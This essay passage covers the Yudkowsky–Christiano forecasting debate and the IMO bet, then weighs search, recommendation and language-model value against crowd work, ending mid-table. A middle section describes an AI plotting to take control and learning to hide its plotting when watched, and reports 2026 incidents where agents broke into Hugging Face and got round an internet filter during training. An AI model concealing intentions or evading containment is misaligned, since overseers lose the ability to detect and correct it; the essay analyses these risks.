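In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into forecasts. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output was comparable to people's. He expected crappy coding assistants, as he put it, and then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before AI did anything more dramatic. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and that it would be spending something more like trillions by the time AI was about to transform the economy. He thought that with that much competition, no small team was likely to leap past everybody else.

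Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought strange and impressive prototypes might appear along the way, but he did not expect output to double over any four-year period before then.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed greatly but had trouble finding something to bet on, because both expected the next few years to look fairly normal. Yudkowsky's own summary was that in his story business continues as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while in Christiano's smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both were inclined to extend straight-line trends. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology and asked Yudkowsky to choose. Yudkowsky answered that trends sometimes break and sometimes don't, and that he couldn't say in advance which ones would. This frustrated Christiano,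 who thought that if Yudkowsky really believed surprises were common, he should be willing to put 20 percent on events that Christiano put at 5 percent, and that after a few dozen of those they would know who was right.

They also wanted to forecast different things. Christiano was happy to forecast revenue, spending and test scores, while Yudkowsky wanted to know when an AI would first be able to do some particular thing. The pseudonymous writer Gwern joined in to defend Yudkowsky's focus, using GPT-3 as an example. Researchers could predict fairly well how perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) would fall as the model got bigger, but Gwern didn't know of anyone who had used that to predict which new abilities would appear. Christiano replied that he was ready to forecast abilities too, if someone said how to measure them.

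Crowd work and fighting differ in the same way. Whether AI is worth more than crowd workers depends on prices and error rates, the kind of thing Christiano's method handles well. Winning a fight would be a first, and there may be no trend to extrapolate until it has happened.

Another obstacle was that they formed their views differently. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion that followed the debates, several people tried to work out why Yudkowsky so often talked about his "mainline", a single connected story of how things would go. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had also debated him, said that he spread his probability over many possible futures and couldn't see why anyone should aim to have a mainline about something so uncertain. Christiano held a similar view, and also suggested that Yudkowsky was sure of certain regularities that held across all his possible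 worlds. Yudkowsky would therefore find a hopeful scenario that broke one of these regularities plainly improbable, while the person he was talking to would think it improbable only in the way that every detailed scenario is.

The most revealing exchange was about EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. It needed perhaps a quarter as much experience as the best comparable version of MuZero, an earlier system from the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky at first took this as a refutation of Christiano's view, because it was a large jump in what he considered an important area. Christiano replied that few people had been working on the problem, that earlier years had probably also brought twofold or fourfold improvements, and that nothing of economic importance depended on it. Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge his view, and Christiano said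 a big application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to contain the crucial idea for making robots work.

### The mathematics olympiad

They eventually found one clear disagreement, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students with six very hard problems. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to see an AI win gold in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of that at about 1 percent, then gave less than 4 percent for a gold by the end of 2025. He raised this estimate after finding from old IMO papers that four correct solutions were sometimes enough for gold.

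*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final probabilities. Christiano gave 8 percent to an AI winning gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent to a gold. They bet only their credit as forecasters, with no money at stake. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given twice as much probability to that outcome (16/8 = 2), so anyone who had trusted the two men equally should then give him twice the weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

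In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or the internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed the result.

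Yudkowsky won. Christiano had written that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. But he had also noted that few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, and that proofs were not worth much money.

The advance to a gold medal was also more gradual than it sounds. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written just before the contest, noted that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. In 2025 AI solved five, which was enough for gold. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The result is therefore better evidence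 of fast progress than of sudden jumps. AI won gold sooner than Christiano had thought likely, but through the kind of gradual progress he'd have recognised.

The kind of AI may matter more. AlphaProof was a specialised system that wrote formal proofs. A year later a language model did better, and Wei stressed that OpenAI hadn't relied on narrow methods built for the contest. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the argument about generality, since a broad kind of model overtook a specialist at its own task. It's weaker evidence about fighting, because mathematics doesn't require a body.

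### Where a field begins and ends

Christiano bases his expectation of smooth progress on how crowded a field is. When only a few people work on something, one of them can make a big jump, but when thousands do, they take the easy gains quickly and then advance in small steps. One reader of the conversations objected that the prediction depends on how you define the field. The Wright brothers' jump was to be expected if their field was heavier-than-air machines, which hardly anyone was building, but not if it included balloons and airships, which quite a lot of people were working on. If a small group one day built a powerful AI using a new method, a defender of Christiano's theory could say afterwards that the method had been an uncrowded field of its own.

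In the same discussion Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in any area with a lot of money in it, people notice the new method and start to invest long before it pulls ahead. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. People can then track the performance of both methods and extend the two curves to see roughly where they will cross. The reader answered that this works for commercial products, but that an AI might be dangerous while it was still a laboratory prototype and its curve had barely begun.

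The objection is stronger for fighting than for crowd work. Many people have worked on recognising pictures and transcribing speech, however you define the field. Almost no one seems to work on robot fighting itself, but a fair number work on robot movement and a great many work on AI. Christiano's theory predicts a jump if the field is robot fighting and steady progress if it is AI, but it gives no way to choose between them. His point about crossing curves is more useful, because we can at least check whether robots are getting steadily better at the skills a fight needs.

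### Whether safety lessons carry over

Even if the gap turns out to be long, Yudkowsky expects people to learn little during it that will help with more powerful systems, because a small increase in ability can completely change what it makes sense for an AI to do. An AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its programmers would do best to behave well, since they would probably catch it if it didn't, but it would lose that reason once it could hide all of it. Anyone who had tested the weaker version would have seen a harmless system and might reasonably expect the stronger one to be harmless too.

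Yudkowsky described how this might happen. At some stage an AI works out that it could get more of what it wants by taking control, and it plots openly because it hasn't thought to hide the plan. The programmers see this and train it to stop. Later the AI realises that it is being watched, and the programmers no longer see any plotting. They can't tell whether the training worked or the AI learned to hide, because the record would look clean either way. Yudkowsky expected them to congratulate themselves and carry on.

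The natural reply is that concealment is a skill, so AIs that hide their intentions badly should appear before any that hide them perfectly, and engineers can catch and study the early ones. Yudkowsky answers that an AI that was bad at concealment would know it and wouldn't try. I'm not fully convinced, because an AI that is bad at hiding things may also be bad at judging how well it has hidden them. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a young AI might mistakenly try to copy itself onto the internet too early, and he thought it more likely than not that there would be a period of open plotting before any AI learned to hide.

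So both sides can accept that there will probably be warnings, and much depends on how people respond to them. Yudkowsky was pessimistic, pointing out that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans but changed American institutions very little. He expected AI companies to find some excuse to go on.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both temporarily stopped some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that the pause lasted two weeks and that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several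 weeks. Both companies gave up valuable time in a race with competitors, which counts against the prediction that companies would simply explain the warnings away.

They are much weaker evidence that the companies learned what they needed to. There was another incident about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Whatever OpenAI had fixed over the summer did not prevent an agent from getting out by another route, although an optimist can say that OpenAI noticed the second escape and reacted more strongly than it had to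 the first. The models were only slightly more advanced than their predecessors, so the second escape isn't encouraging for anyone who hopes that lessons will carry over a much larger difference in ability.

In all of these incidents, people could also see the agents misbehaving. On Yudkowsky's account, that makes the incidents typical of the early period, and the real test comes when they stop. OpenAI and Anthropic would then need a way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one that behaves carefully without relying on its behaviour, such as reading its plans from its internal workings. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought researchers were very far from being able to do this even with GPT-3.

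## How to compare the value of search and recommendation systems with crowd work

By 2005 search engines and recommendation systems already served huge numbers of people, so AI may have become more valuable than crowd work before Mechanical Turk opened. That depends on what "more valuable" means, and partly on how much of a search engine's work is done by people.

### How a search engine ranks pages

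A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Its software follows links from page to page, copies what it finds and builds an index of which pages contain each word. When someone searches for "can opener repair", the engine looks up those words and may find a million pages, which it has to rank in a fraction of a second.

Early engines relied heavily on how often the words appeared on a page, so site owners could climb the ranking by repeating them. Google's PageRank was harder to cheat. It treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote from a high-scoring page counts for more. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so the score of a page *p* is

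score(*p*) = Σ score(*q*) / links(*q*),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and links(*q*) is the number of links on *q*.

Suppose the whole web is three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores that fit the formula and add up to 1 are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A has only one incoming link but ties with C, which has two, because A's link comes from a high-scoring page that links to nothing else. (The full version also gives every page a small fixed amount, so that score doesn't pile up in groups of pages that link only to one another.)

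A page's PageRank is the same for every query, so the engine combines it with measures of how well the page matches the query and records of what earlier searchers did. According to court documents from the American antitrust case against Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, the company collects data on which result a person clicks, how long they hover over a link and how quickly they return from the page. A quick return suggests the page wasn't useful. Google trains a ranking system called Navboost on 13 months of such data.

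Google also pays people to score sample results against written guidelines. Their scores help the company decide whether to adopt a change to its ranking software, but don't directly affect how the pages they score are ranked. This is close to crowd work, because the rater sees a query and a page and judges how well they match.

### How a recommendation system predicts choices

Netflix's older recommendation method, matrix factorization, starts from a table with a row for each member, a column for each film, and ratings in the few cells where a member has rated a film. The software gives every member and every film a short list of numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings. It can then use the numbers to predict the missing ratings. If a member's numbers are (2, 0.5) and a film's are (2, 0), the predicted rating is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. For a film with the numbers (0,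 2), it is 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. No one chooses what the numbers stand for, though the first might reflect how funny a film is.

Predicted ratings mattered most when Netflix sent out DVDs by post. Streaming let the company record what people watched, when and on which device, and which suggestions they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) report in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a typical member loses interest after spending 60 to 90 seconds choosing and looking at 10 to 20 titles. The software therefore ranks the catalogue separately for each member, gives some weight to overall popularity, and fills a homepage of about 40 rows so that something appealing is near the top.

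Newer methods also account for the order in which people watch things. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modelled the viewing of two million American members, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. The model summarises each person's current preferences from the sequence of titles they have watched, rather than storing a fixed set of tastes, and uses that summary to predict their next choice.

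Search and recommendation systems depend on people, most of them unpaid. In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, Evans argues that any large consumer internet service is partly a Mechanical Turk, because it learns from what its users do. Amazon can suggest bubble wrap to someone buying packing tape because earlier customers bought both. On this view, comparing search with crowd work means comparing software plus an unpaid crowd with a paid crowd.

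It's hard to say how much credit the unpaid crowd deserves. According to the court documents, user data is a critical input at every stage of search. But *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's search logs, concluded that sharing Google's click data with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares. Both could be right, because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, already has plenty of clicks, and a thousandth click on the same result adds much less than the first few did.

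### Three measures of "more valuable"

The broadest measure is total value, which is everything people would lose if the system disappeared. It includes benefits that nobody pays for, which matters a lot for free services.

A narrower measure is the price a buyer would pay for the same output. Suppose a requester asks *n* workers the same question and pays each of them *w*. The platform adds a fee of *f* (20 percent is 0.2), and the requester's own time costs *s* per question. The answer is worth *B* to the requester. Then the most that the requester would pay for an equally good answer from an AI is

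*P* = min(*B*, *nw*(1 + *f*) + *s*).

With three workers at 7 cents each, a 20 percent fee and no other costs, the crowd's answer costs about 25 cents. A requester who values the answer at a dollar would pay an AI provider up to 25 cents for it. A requester who values it at only 15 cents would not hire the crowd, and would pay the AI provider at most 15 cents.

The remaining measure is value added per unit of cost. Let *V* be what the buyer gains by using the system, *V*₀ what the buyer would gain from the best alternative after paying for it, and *C* what the system costs. Then

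*R* = (*V* − *V*₀) / *C*,

and the system is the better buy when *R* is above 1. Suppose a shop would earn an extra $1,000 from having its photographs labelled. Crowd workers would charge $250, leaving $750, and an AI would charge $10. The AI's ratio is (1,000 − 750)/10 = 25. Now suppose another company offers equally good AI labels for $12. The best alternative leaves the shop with $988, and the ratio for the first AI drops to 1.2, although its labels are as good as before.

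These measures can give different results for the same system. Search might have enormous total value while any one search engine adds little, because people could switch to another.

### What search and recommendations are worth

Economists usually estimate the total value of a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered participants various sums to go without a service for a set period. In some of the experiments, participants were paid only if they gave up the service. The median Facebook user needed about $48 to give it up for a month.

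Search engines came out far higher. The median user wanted $17,530 to go without them for a year, compared with $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, according to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers worked. Multiplying the search figure by the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 gives $3.6 trillion, more than a tenth of annual US GDP. A median times a headcount is not a proper total, but it shows how large these answers are.

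These valuations are large partly because people were asked how much they would accept to give up search, not how much they would pay to keep it. Someone who earns $40,000 a year could hardly pay $17,530 for search but could easily ask for that much to give it up. People were also asked about losing every search engine at once, which would make many people's jobs very difficult. And a year without search is much harder to enforce than a month without Facebook.

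Earlier estimates were much lower. ITIF's *how digital services boost consumer welfare* (2023) cites a 2011 McKinsey survey that put the value of free internet services to American and European users at about €100 billion a year. It also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, who estimated $106 billion a year for the United States, or about $500 a person. The 2019 figure for search alone is 35 times Brynjolfsson and Oh's figure for all free online services. The gap is too wide to be explained mainly by people using search more in the years between. The total value of search is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

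The value that one search engine adds over the next best is far smaller. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment in which they paid some people to make Bing their default. ProMarket reports that, in the researchers' model, changing the default away from Google costs a consumer $70.92 a year, about 1/250 of the $17,530. Because people can change the default back, the $70.92 is less than the loss from having no Google at all, but it is more relevant to someone choosing between two engines.

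There are newer figures for chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for one month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. They fitted a curve to the answers of 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 people in March 2026. The average amount needed rose from $98 to $124.50. They then calculated the yearly total for 2026 as

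$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion,

up from $116 billion the year before. By comparison, they put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at $14.2 billion in 2025.

Most of that $172 billion comes from a minority of users. The median user wanted only about $11.50 a month, and using that figure instead of the average lowers the total to $16 billion. But the average may be too low, because 12 percent turned down even $500 and the researchers counted no value above that. The questions were also hypothetical.

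The median was $138 a year for chatbots and $17,530 for search, but this 127-fold difference doesn't measure how much more search is worth. People who give up chatbots can still use a search engine, while those who gave up search engines in 2019 had no chatbot to use instead.

The best-known estimate of what recommendations are worth comes from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix. They wrote that they thought personalization and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer members cancelled. With 65 million members, that is about $15 a year per member. They didn't show how they arrived at this figure, so it is better to treat it as an informed opinion than as a measurement.

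They also reported that the system influenced about 80 percent of the hours people streamed, but the later study suggests that Netflix would keep most of its viewing without it, because people often watch a recommended show that they would have found anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to estimate how much viewing would fall if Netflix replaced its current recommendations. It would fall by 16 percent with random recommendations, by 12 percent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 4 percent with the matrix factorization of ten years earlier.

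These are predictions from a model, but the researchers checked it against a randomized experiment that changed how often different kinds of title appeared. Its predictions of how viewers would switch correlated at 0.86 with what happened. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company and the sixth had been a paid contractor, though the result is less flattering to Netflix than the 80 percent figure.

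### What crowd work is worth

The best data on crowd workers' pay come from a browser plug-in that some MTurk workers installed to track their earnings. Hara, Adams and colleagues used it to follow 2,676 workers through 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017 (*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, 2017). They found a median wage of about $2 an hour and a mean of $3.13.

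The same study found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. One reason for the difference is that low-paying requesters posted far more work. Another is that workers spent a lot of unpaid time looking for tasks, doing tasks that requesters rejected, and starting tasks they never submitted. If that time isn't counted, the median rises to $3.18 an hour.

For the price measure, the pay per task matters more than the hourly wage, because requesters don't pay for the time workers spend looking for tasks. The average worker in the study did 1,302 tasks and earned $95.96, or about 7 cents a task. The workers chose to install the plug-in, so they may not have been typical, and the figures are about ten years old.

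We can use these numbers to roughly estimate how much requesters paid workers across the whole platform each year. The average worker used the plug-in for about 70 days, so $95.96 corresponds to roughly $500 a year. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports more than 500,000 workers. If they had all earned $500 a year, requesters would have paid them $250 million a year. The true figure was probably much lower, since many people who sign up for such a platform do little or no work on it.

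### Did search pass the milestone long ago?

Search was almost certainly worth more in total than crowd work when MTurk opened. About a billion people were online then, so search would have matched crowd work's $250 million a year if they valued it at an average of 25 cents each. Wages understate the value of crowd work, because requesters presumably gained more than they paid. But even if the work was worth ten times its price, search would only have had to be worth $2.50 a year to each person. The $17,530 estimate is uncertain, but a figure a thousand times smaller would still be enough.

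Crowd workers labelled data for AI, which complicates the comparison. MTurk workers, for instance, sorted the millions of photographs in ImageNet, which researchers used to train and test the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. If we value the workers and the software by what would have been lost without each, we count some of the same money twice. This is unlikely to reverse the result for search, which relied mostly on links and clicks.

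The argument is much weaker if the milestone is about replacing workers, because nobody could have hired a crowd to do what Google does. If a worker needed ten seconds to judge each of 100 candidate pages, a query would take about 17 minutes and cost $1.40 at $5 an hour. A billion queries a day would take 35 million people working eight hours each. Hardly anyone would pay $1.40 and wait 17 minutes to find out how to mend a can opener. In the price formula, *B* is far below the crowd's price, so the crowd's price doesn't affect what search is worth.

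Yahoo's paid editors did something similar in the 1990s when they sorted websites by topic, and search engines eventually replaced them. But the editors were not crowd workers, and they made one catalogue for everybody rather than a new ranking for each query.

The comparison is closer for recommendations. If Netflix in 2015 had paid a crowd worker 10 cents a week, plus a 20 percent fee, to choose titles for each of its 65 million members, it would have spent about $400 million a year, less than the $1 billion the company thought its software was saving.

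Crowd workers would probably have chosen recommendations badly. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*. People tend to prefer the list that looks more relevant, which includes the original British version, but the other list did better when Netflix tried both on its members. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that one of them couldn't tell which of two rankings made for him was better. Netflix tests versions by giving them to large groups of members for two to six months and comparing how much they watch and how many cancel. The software therefore did something that people couldn't do at any price, so its success is weak evidence of whether AI could do the work that people were doing.

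Search and crowd work can also grow together, because a company that spends more on its search engine may hire more raters and buy more labels. If AI's success raises the demand for crowd workers, it is odd to say that AI has overtaken them.

### Language models do the same tasks

Language models made the comparison much more direct. A requester can give a model the same photograph and instructions as a worker, then compare their accuracy and cost on each task. If the model is accurate enough, the price formula applies unchanged, and the model is the better buy at any price below *P*. The requester doesn't have to estimate how much money people would accept to live without the model.

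The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study that found up to 46 percent of MTurk workers using AI to do their tasks. Requesters paid these workers human rates for AI answers, and the workers kept the difference between their pay and the cost of the AI. This is better evidence that AI can replace crowd workers than the closure of MTurk, for which Amazon gave no reason beyond an assessment of its services.

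Language models have also changed where the human input comes from. A recommendation system used to need its own users' clicks before it could recommend anything well. Evans suggests that a new company may now be able to rent a general model instead, trained on text and pictures that people produced over centuries. Such a model might infer that somebody who buys packing tape is moving house and needs home insurance, which Amazon's purchase records probably wouldn't reveal. So one kind of system may come to do both recommendation and crowd work, which were separate when MTurk opened.

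Competition among language models makes revenue a poor guide to when AI becomes worth more than crowd workers. Suppose requesters buy a million labels a year from crowd workers at 25 cents each, or $250,000 in all. Several AI companies then offer labels of the same quality and compete until the price is 1 cent. AI now does all the work and earns $10,000. The labels are worth as much to the requesters as before, because they would still pay up to 25 cents each if people were the only alternative. But AI's revenue from labelling might never exceed what crowd workers used to earn, so a forecaster who relied on revenue could miss the milestone.

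## When AI overtook crowd workers at their own tasks

Some researchers have given crowd workers and software the same microtasks and scored both against the same answers. These tests are more direct evidence about the crowd-work milestone than any estimate of a search engine's value. They suggest that AI was better value for money on one narrow kind of task by about 2010 and on much text labelling by 2023.

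### A classifier built for one job

Yelp, the local business review site, published an early comparison of AI and crowd workers. Its users submitted hundreds of thousands of corrections to business listings every year, some of them jokes, and the company hired MTurk workers to check them. Paul W. (2011) summarised the results in *Towards Building a High-Quality Workforce with Mechanical Turk*, a post on Yelp's engineering blog. He and his colleagues had presented them in a 2010 workshop paper.

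Yelp first had to find competent workers. *AI Defeats the Hivemind* (Mims, 2010) reports that only 79 of 4,660 people, or 1.7 percent, passed a multiple-choice test on identifying a business's category, phone number and address. Paul W. gives a pass rate of 35.6 percent for the basic multiple-choice test, which would be about 1,660 people. Mims's figure suggests that almost none of the workers were competent, while Paul W.'s suggests a mixture of good workers and spammers. Yelp also tested workers on corrections that its experts had already judged, so 79 may be the number left after several rounds, but neither writer says so.

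Yelp gave each task to three of the workers who had passed and took the majority answer, or sometimes the answer of the worker with the best record.

The software was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that engineers also use to filter spam. It learns from examples how common each category is and how often each word turns up in that category. For a business whose reviews contain the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the score of category *c* is

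score(*c*) = *P*(*c*) × *P*(*w*₁ | *c*) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the share of businesses in the category and *P*(*w* | *c*) is the chance that a business in the category has the word *w* in its reviews. The classifier picks the category with the highest score.

Suppose 80 percent of businesses are restaurants and 20 percent are garages. The word "oil" appears in the reviews of 10 percent of restaurants and 90 percent of garages, and "service" appears in 60 percent of both. A business with both words in its reviews scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.048 as a restaurant and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108 as a garage. The classifier picks garage, although restaurants are four times as common. Statisticians call the method naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words like "oil" and "brakes" often appear together. The method also works with clues other than words.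 Yelp's *Event Listing Classifier* (2013) describes using it to tell event listings from ordinary businesses, partly by who had created the listing.

Yelp trained the category classifier on more than 12 million reviews and business names, and added a few simple rules to correct its common mistakes. The combination beat the workers at both accepting good category changes and rejecting bad ones. According to Mims, the classifier named the right category about a third more often than the workers in almost every case, and twice as often for automotive businesses.

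The exact accuracies are hard to establish. World of Weird Things' *how a simple a.i. beat a crowdsourcing service* (2011), a blog post attacking the study, puts the workers' accuracy on categories at 67 percent for the most thorough individuals and 79 percent for the group. Mims must have been comparing the classifier with something lower than 79 percent, since a third more than that would be over 100 percent. A third more than 67 percent would be 89 percent, which is at least possible.

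The main objection in the blog post was that the contest favoured the machine. The classifier could draw on every review of a business, while a worker who didn't recognise the name had to search the web, and was paid about 5 cents a task whether they searched or guessed. This is a good objection if the question is whether software understands businesses better than people do, but it matters much less to the milestone, which depends on what the requester gets for the money. Yelp owned the reviews (its users had written them for free), so being able to use them was a real advantage of the software.

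The pay was also better than some readers thought. Paul W. said that many workers earned between $6 and $9 an hour. The readers had calculated 60 cents an hour by dividing 5 cents by a median time of five minutes, but he explained that the five minutes covered a batch of two to four tasks and that the most common time for a batch was 60 seconds.

The study meets the easiest version of the milestone, that AI is the better buy for one kind of microtask. But a classifier like this has to be built separately for each job. Paying three workers 5 cents each, plus Amazon's original 10 percent fee, costs 16.5 cents per answer. If building the classifier took $10,000 of an engineer's time, the requester would need about 60,000 answers to break even. That could make sense for Yelp, but not for someone with 2,000 photographs to sort.

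Yelp went on hiring people. Paul W. thought that checking phone numbers suited the crowd better than software. Yelp (2015) describes a queue of possible duplicate listings that grew much faster than staff could check it. The engineers wanted a classifier that would merge duplicates automatically, but it needed thousands of correctly labelled pairs to learn from, so they bought labels from CrowdFlower, a competitor of MTurk. Finding duplicates was the job that had led Amazon to create MTurk ten years earlier.

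### A general model given the workers' instructions

A language model removes most of the cost of building a classifier, because the requester can give it the instructions written for the workers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) did this with 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, the policing of what people post online. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant to the subject, picking its topic from six, deciding whether it supported a particular American internet law, and identifying which of fourteen policy angles it took.

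Only MTurk workers in the United States with Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90 percent could take part. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, used in the spring of 2023. It labelled one text at a time and had no training for these tasks.

ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average, and it was more accurate on most of the tasks. Each label cost less than $0.003, which the researchers put at about a thirtieth of the price on MTurk, implying roughly 9 cents for a worker's label. At those prices, 10,000 labels would cost about $30 from ChatGPT and $900 from the crowd, or $2,700 if the requester had three workers label each text and took the majority answer.

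"Accuracy" here means agreement with political science students whom the researchers had trained to use their categories. A worker who read a tweet differently got no credit, even with a good reason. Gilardi and colleagues also scored accuracy only on texts that both students had labelled the same way. The students agreed 79 percent of the time, so this rule dropped about a fifth of the texts, probably the more debatable ones. The test therefore measured who was better at applying the researchers' categories to fairly clear cases. That is reasonable, since it is what this kind of requester wants to buy.

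The study also measured how often two annotators of the same kind gave the same label. Two MTurk workers agreed on about 56 percent of texts. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91 percent at its default setting, and on 97 percent when the researchers turned down the randomness in its answers. This consistency doesn't show that ChatGPT was right, because a program that labelled every tweet "relevant" would also give the same labels on every run.

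Agreement limits accuracy only from above. When two annotators disagree, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share *a* of the texts, and each text has one correct label, their average accuracy can be no higher than

*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2.

For the MTurk workers, this gives an accuracy ceiling of 78 percent, so they made many mistakes. ChatGPT's 97 percent agreement gives a ceiling of 98.5 percent, which hardly limits its possible accuracy, and sets no minimum. On one set of tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT judged relevance correctly only 59 percent of the time, when guessing between the two labels would get 50 percent. It had trouble with tweets about particular users being suspended, which the instructions gave no examples of.

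ChatGPT's lead over crowd workers tended to be larger on the harder tasks, where the trained students agreed less. AI may have overtaken crowd workers partly because the quality of their work had fallen. Gilardi and colleagues mention concerns that MTurk data had declined in quality, and Mims had already claimed in 2010 that the workers were getting worse while the machines got better. Even so, a requester in 2023 would have been better off using the model for most of these tasks.

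This was a much broader win than Yelp's, because the same model did every task without custom engineering. But all the tasks involved labelling text such as tweets, whereas early MTurk jobs also included tagging images and transcribing podcasts, so the result can't show whether AI was the better buy for most microtasks.

### Workers who handed the task to a model

By 2023, a requester who paid for human work could no longer be sure of getting it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that up to 46 percent of MTurk workers were using AI, though that is the top of a range from a small experiment. They paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical research paper to about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 texts from 44 workers.

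They then had to work out which summaries a machine had written. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on summaries people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. It was right 99 percent of the time in testing, and 97 percent for papers it hadn't seen. Of the workers' 46 texts, it gave 21 (46 percent) at least a 50 percent chance of being machine-written, and 15 (33 percent) at least a 98 percent chance. Because there were so few texts, the 95 percent confidence intervals around these two estimates together run from 20 percent to 61 percent.

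Records of what the workers typed support the result. Only five texts involved no pasting, and the detector classed all five as human. Many workers pasted sentences from the original, so pasting alone is weak evidence that they used a chatbot. But 13 texts included pasting and had no single stretch matching the original that made up a tenth or more of the text. The detector attributed 10 of these to a machine, as you'd expect if the workers had pasted them from a chatbot.

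Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. We shouldn't assume that a third of workers were also using ChatGPT to label tweets, because reading a tweet and clicking a button may be quicker than pasting it into ChatGPT. Gilardi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since workers scored 25 points lower than ChatGPT and should have scored about the same if they had all used it.

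Even so, hidden AI use makes any comparison with "human" workers harder to read. Suppose a crowd scores 60 percent on some task and a model scores 80, but 40 percent of the workers are secretly using the model. If the others average *h* percent, then

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × *h* = 60,

and *h* is about 47. The model's real lead over unaided people is 33 points, not 20. In this case the cheating makes AI look less good than it is.

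It has the opposite effect when researchers use crowd labels as the correct answers. A model then gets credit for matching labels that the same kind of model wrote, even when those labels are wrong. This is a reason to prefer tests like Gilardi and colleagues', whose correct answers came from students trained for an earlier project, although the answers for the 2023 tweets were newer.

### Better models and harder language

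Later tests use stronger models and harder tasks. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and language models what "they" referred to in Reddit comments. It could mean a group of people, nobody in particular (as in "a driver should check their mirrors") or one specific person ("my lawyer lost their keys"). Sometimes the answer depended on an earlier comment in the conversation.

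The 73 human annotators each labelled 48 of the 174 comments, while more than 40 combinations of model and instructions labelled all of them. Hartmann wrote the correct answers himself and checked them against a colleague's. The two sets matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. He left out comments that stayed ambiguous even in context.

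| Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single person | 95.7% |
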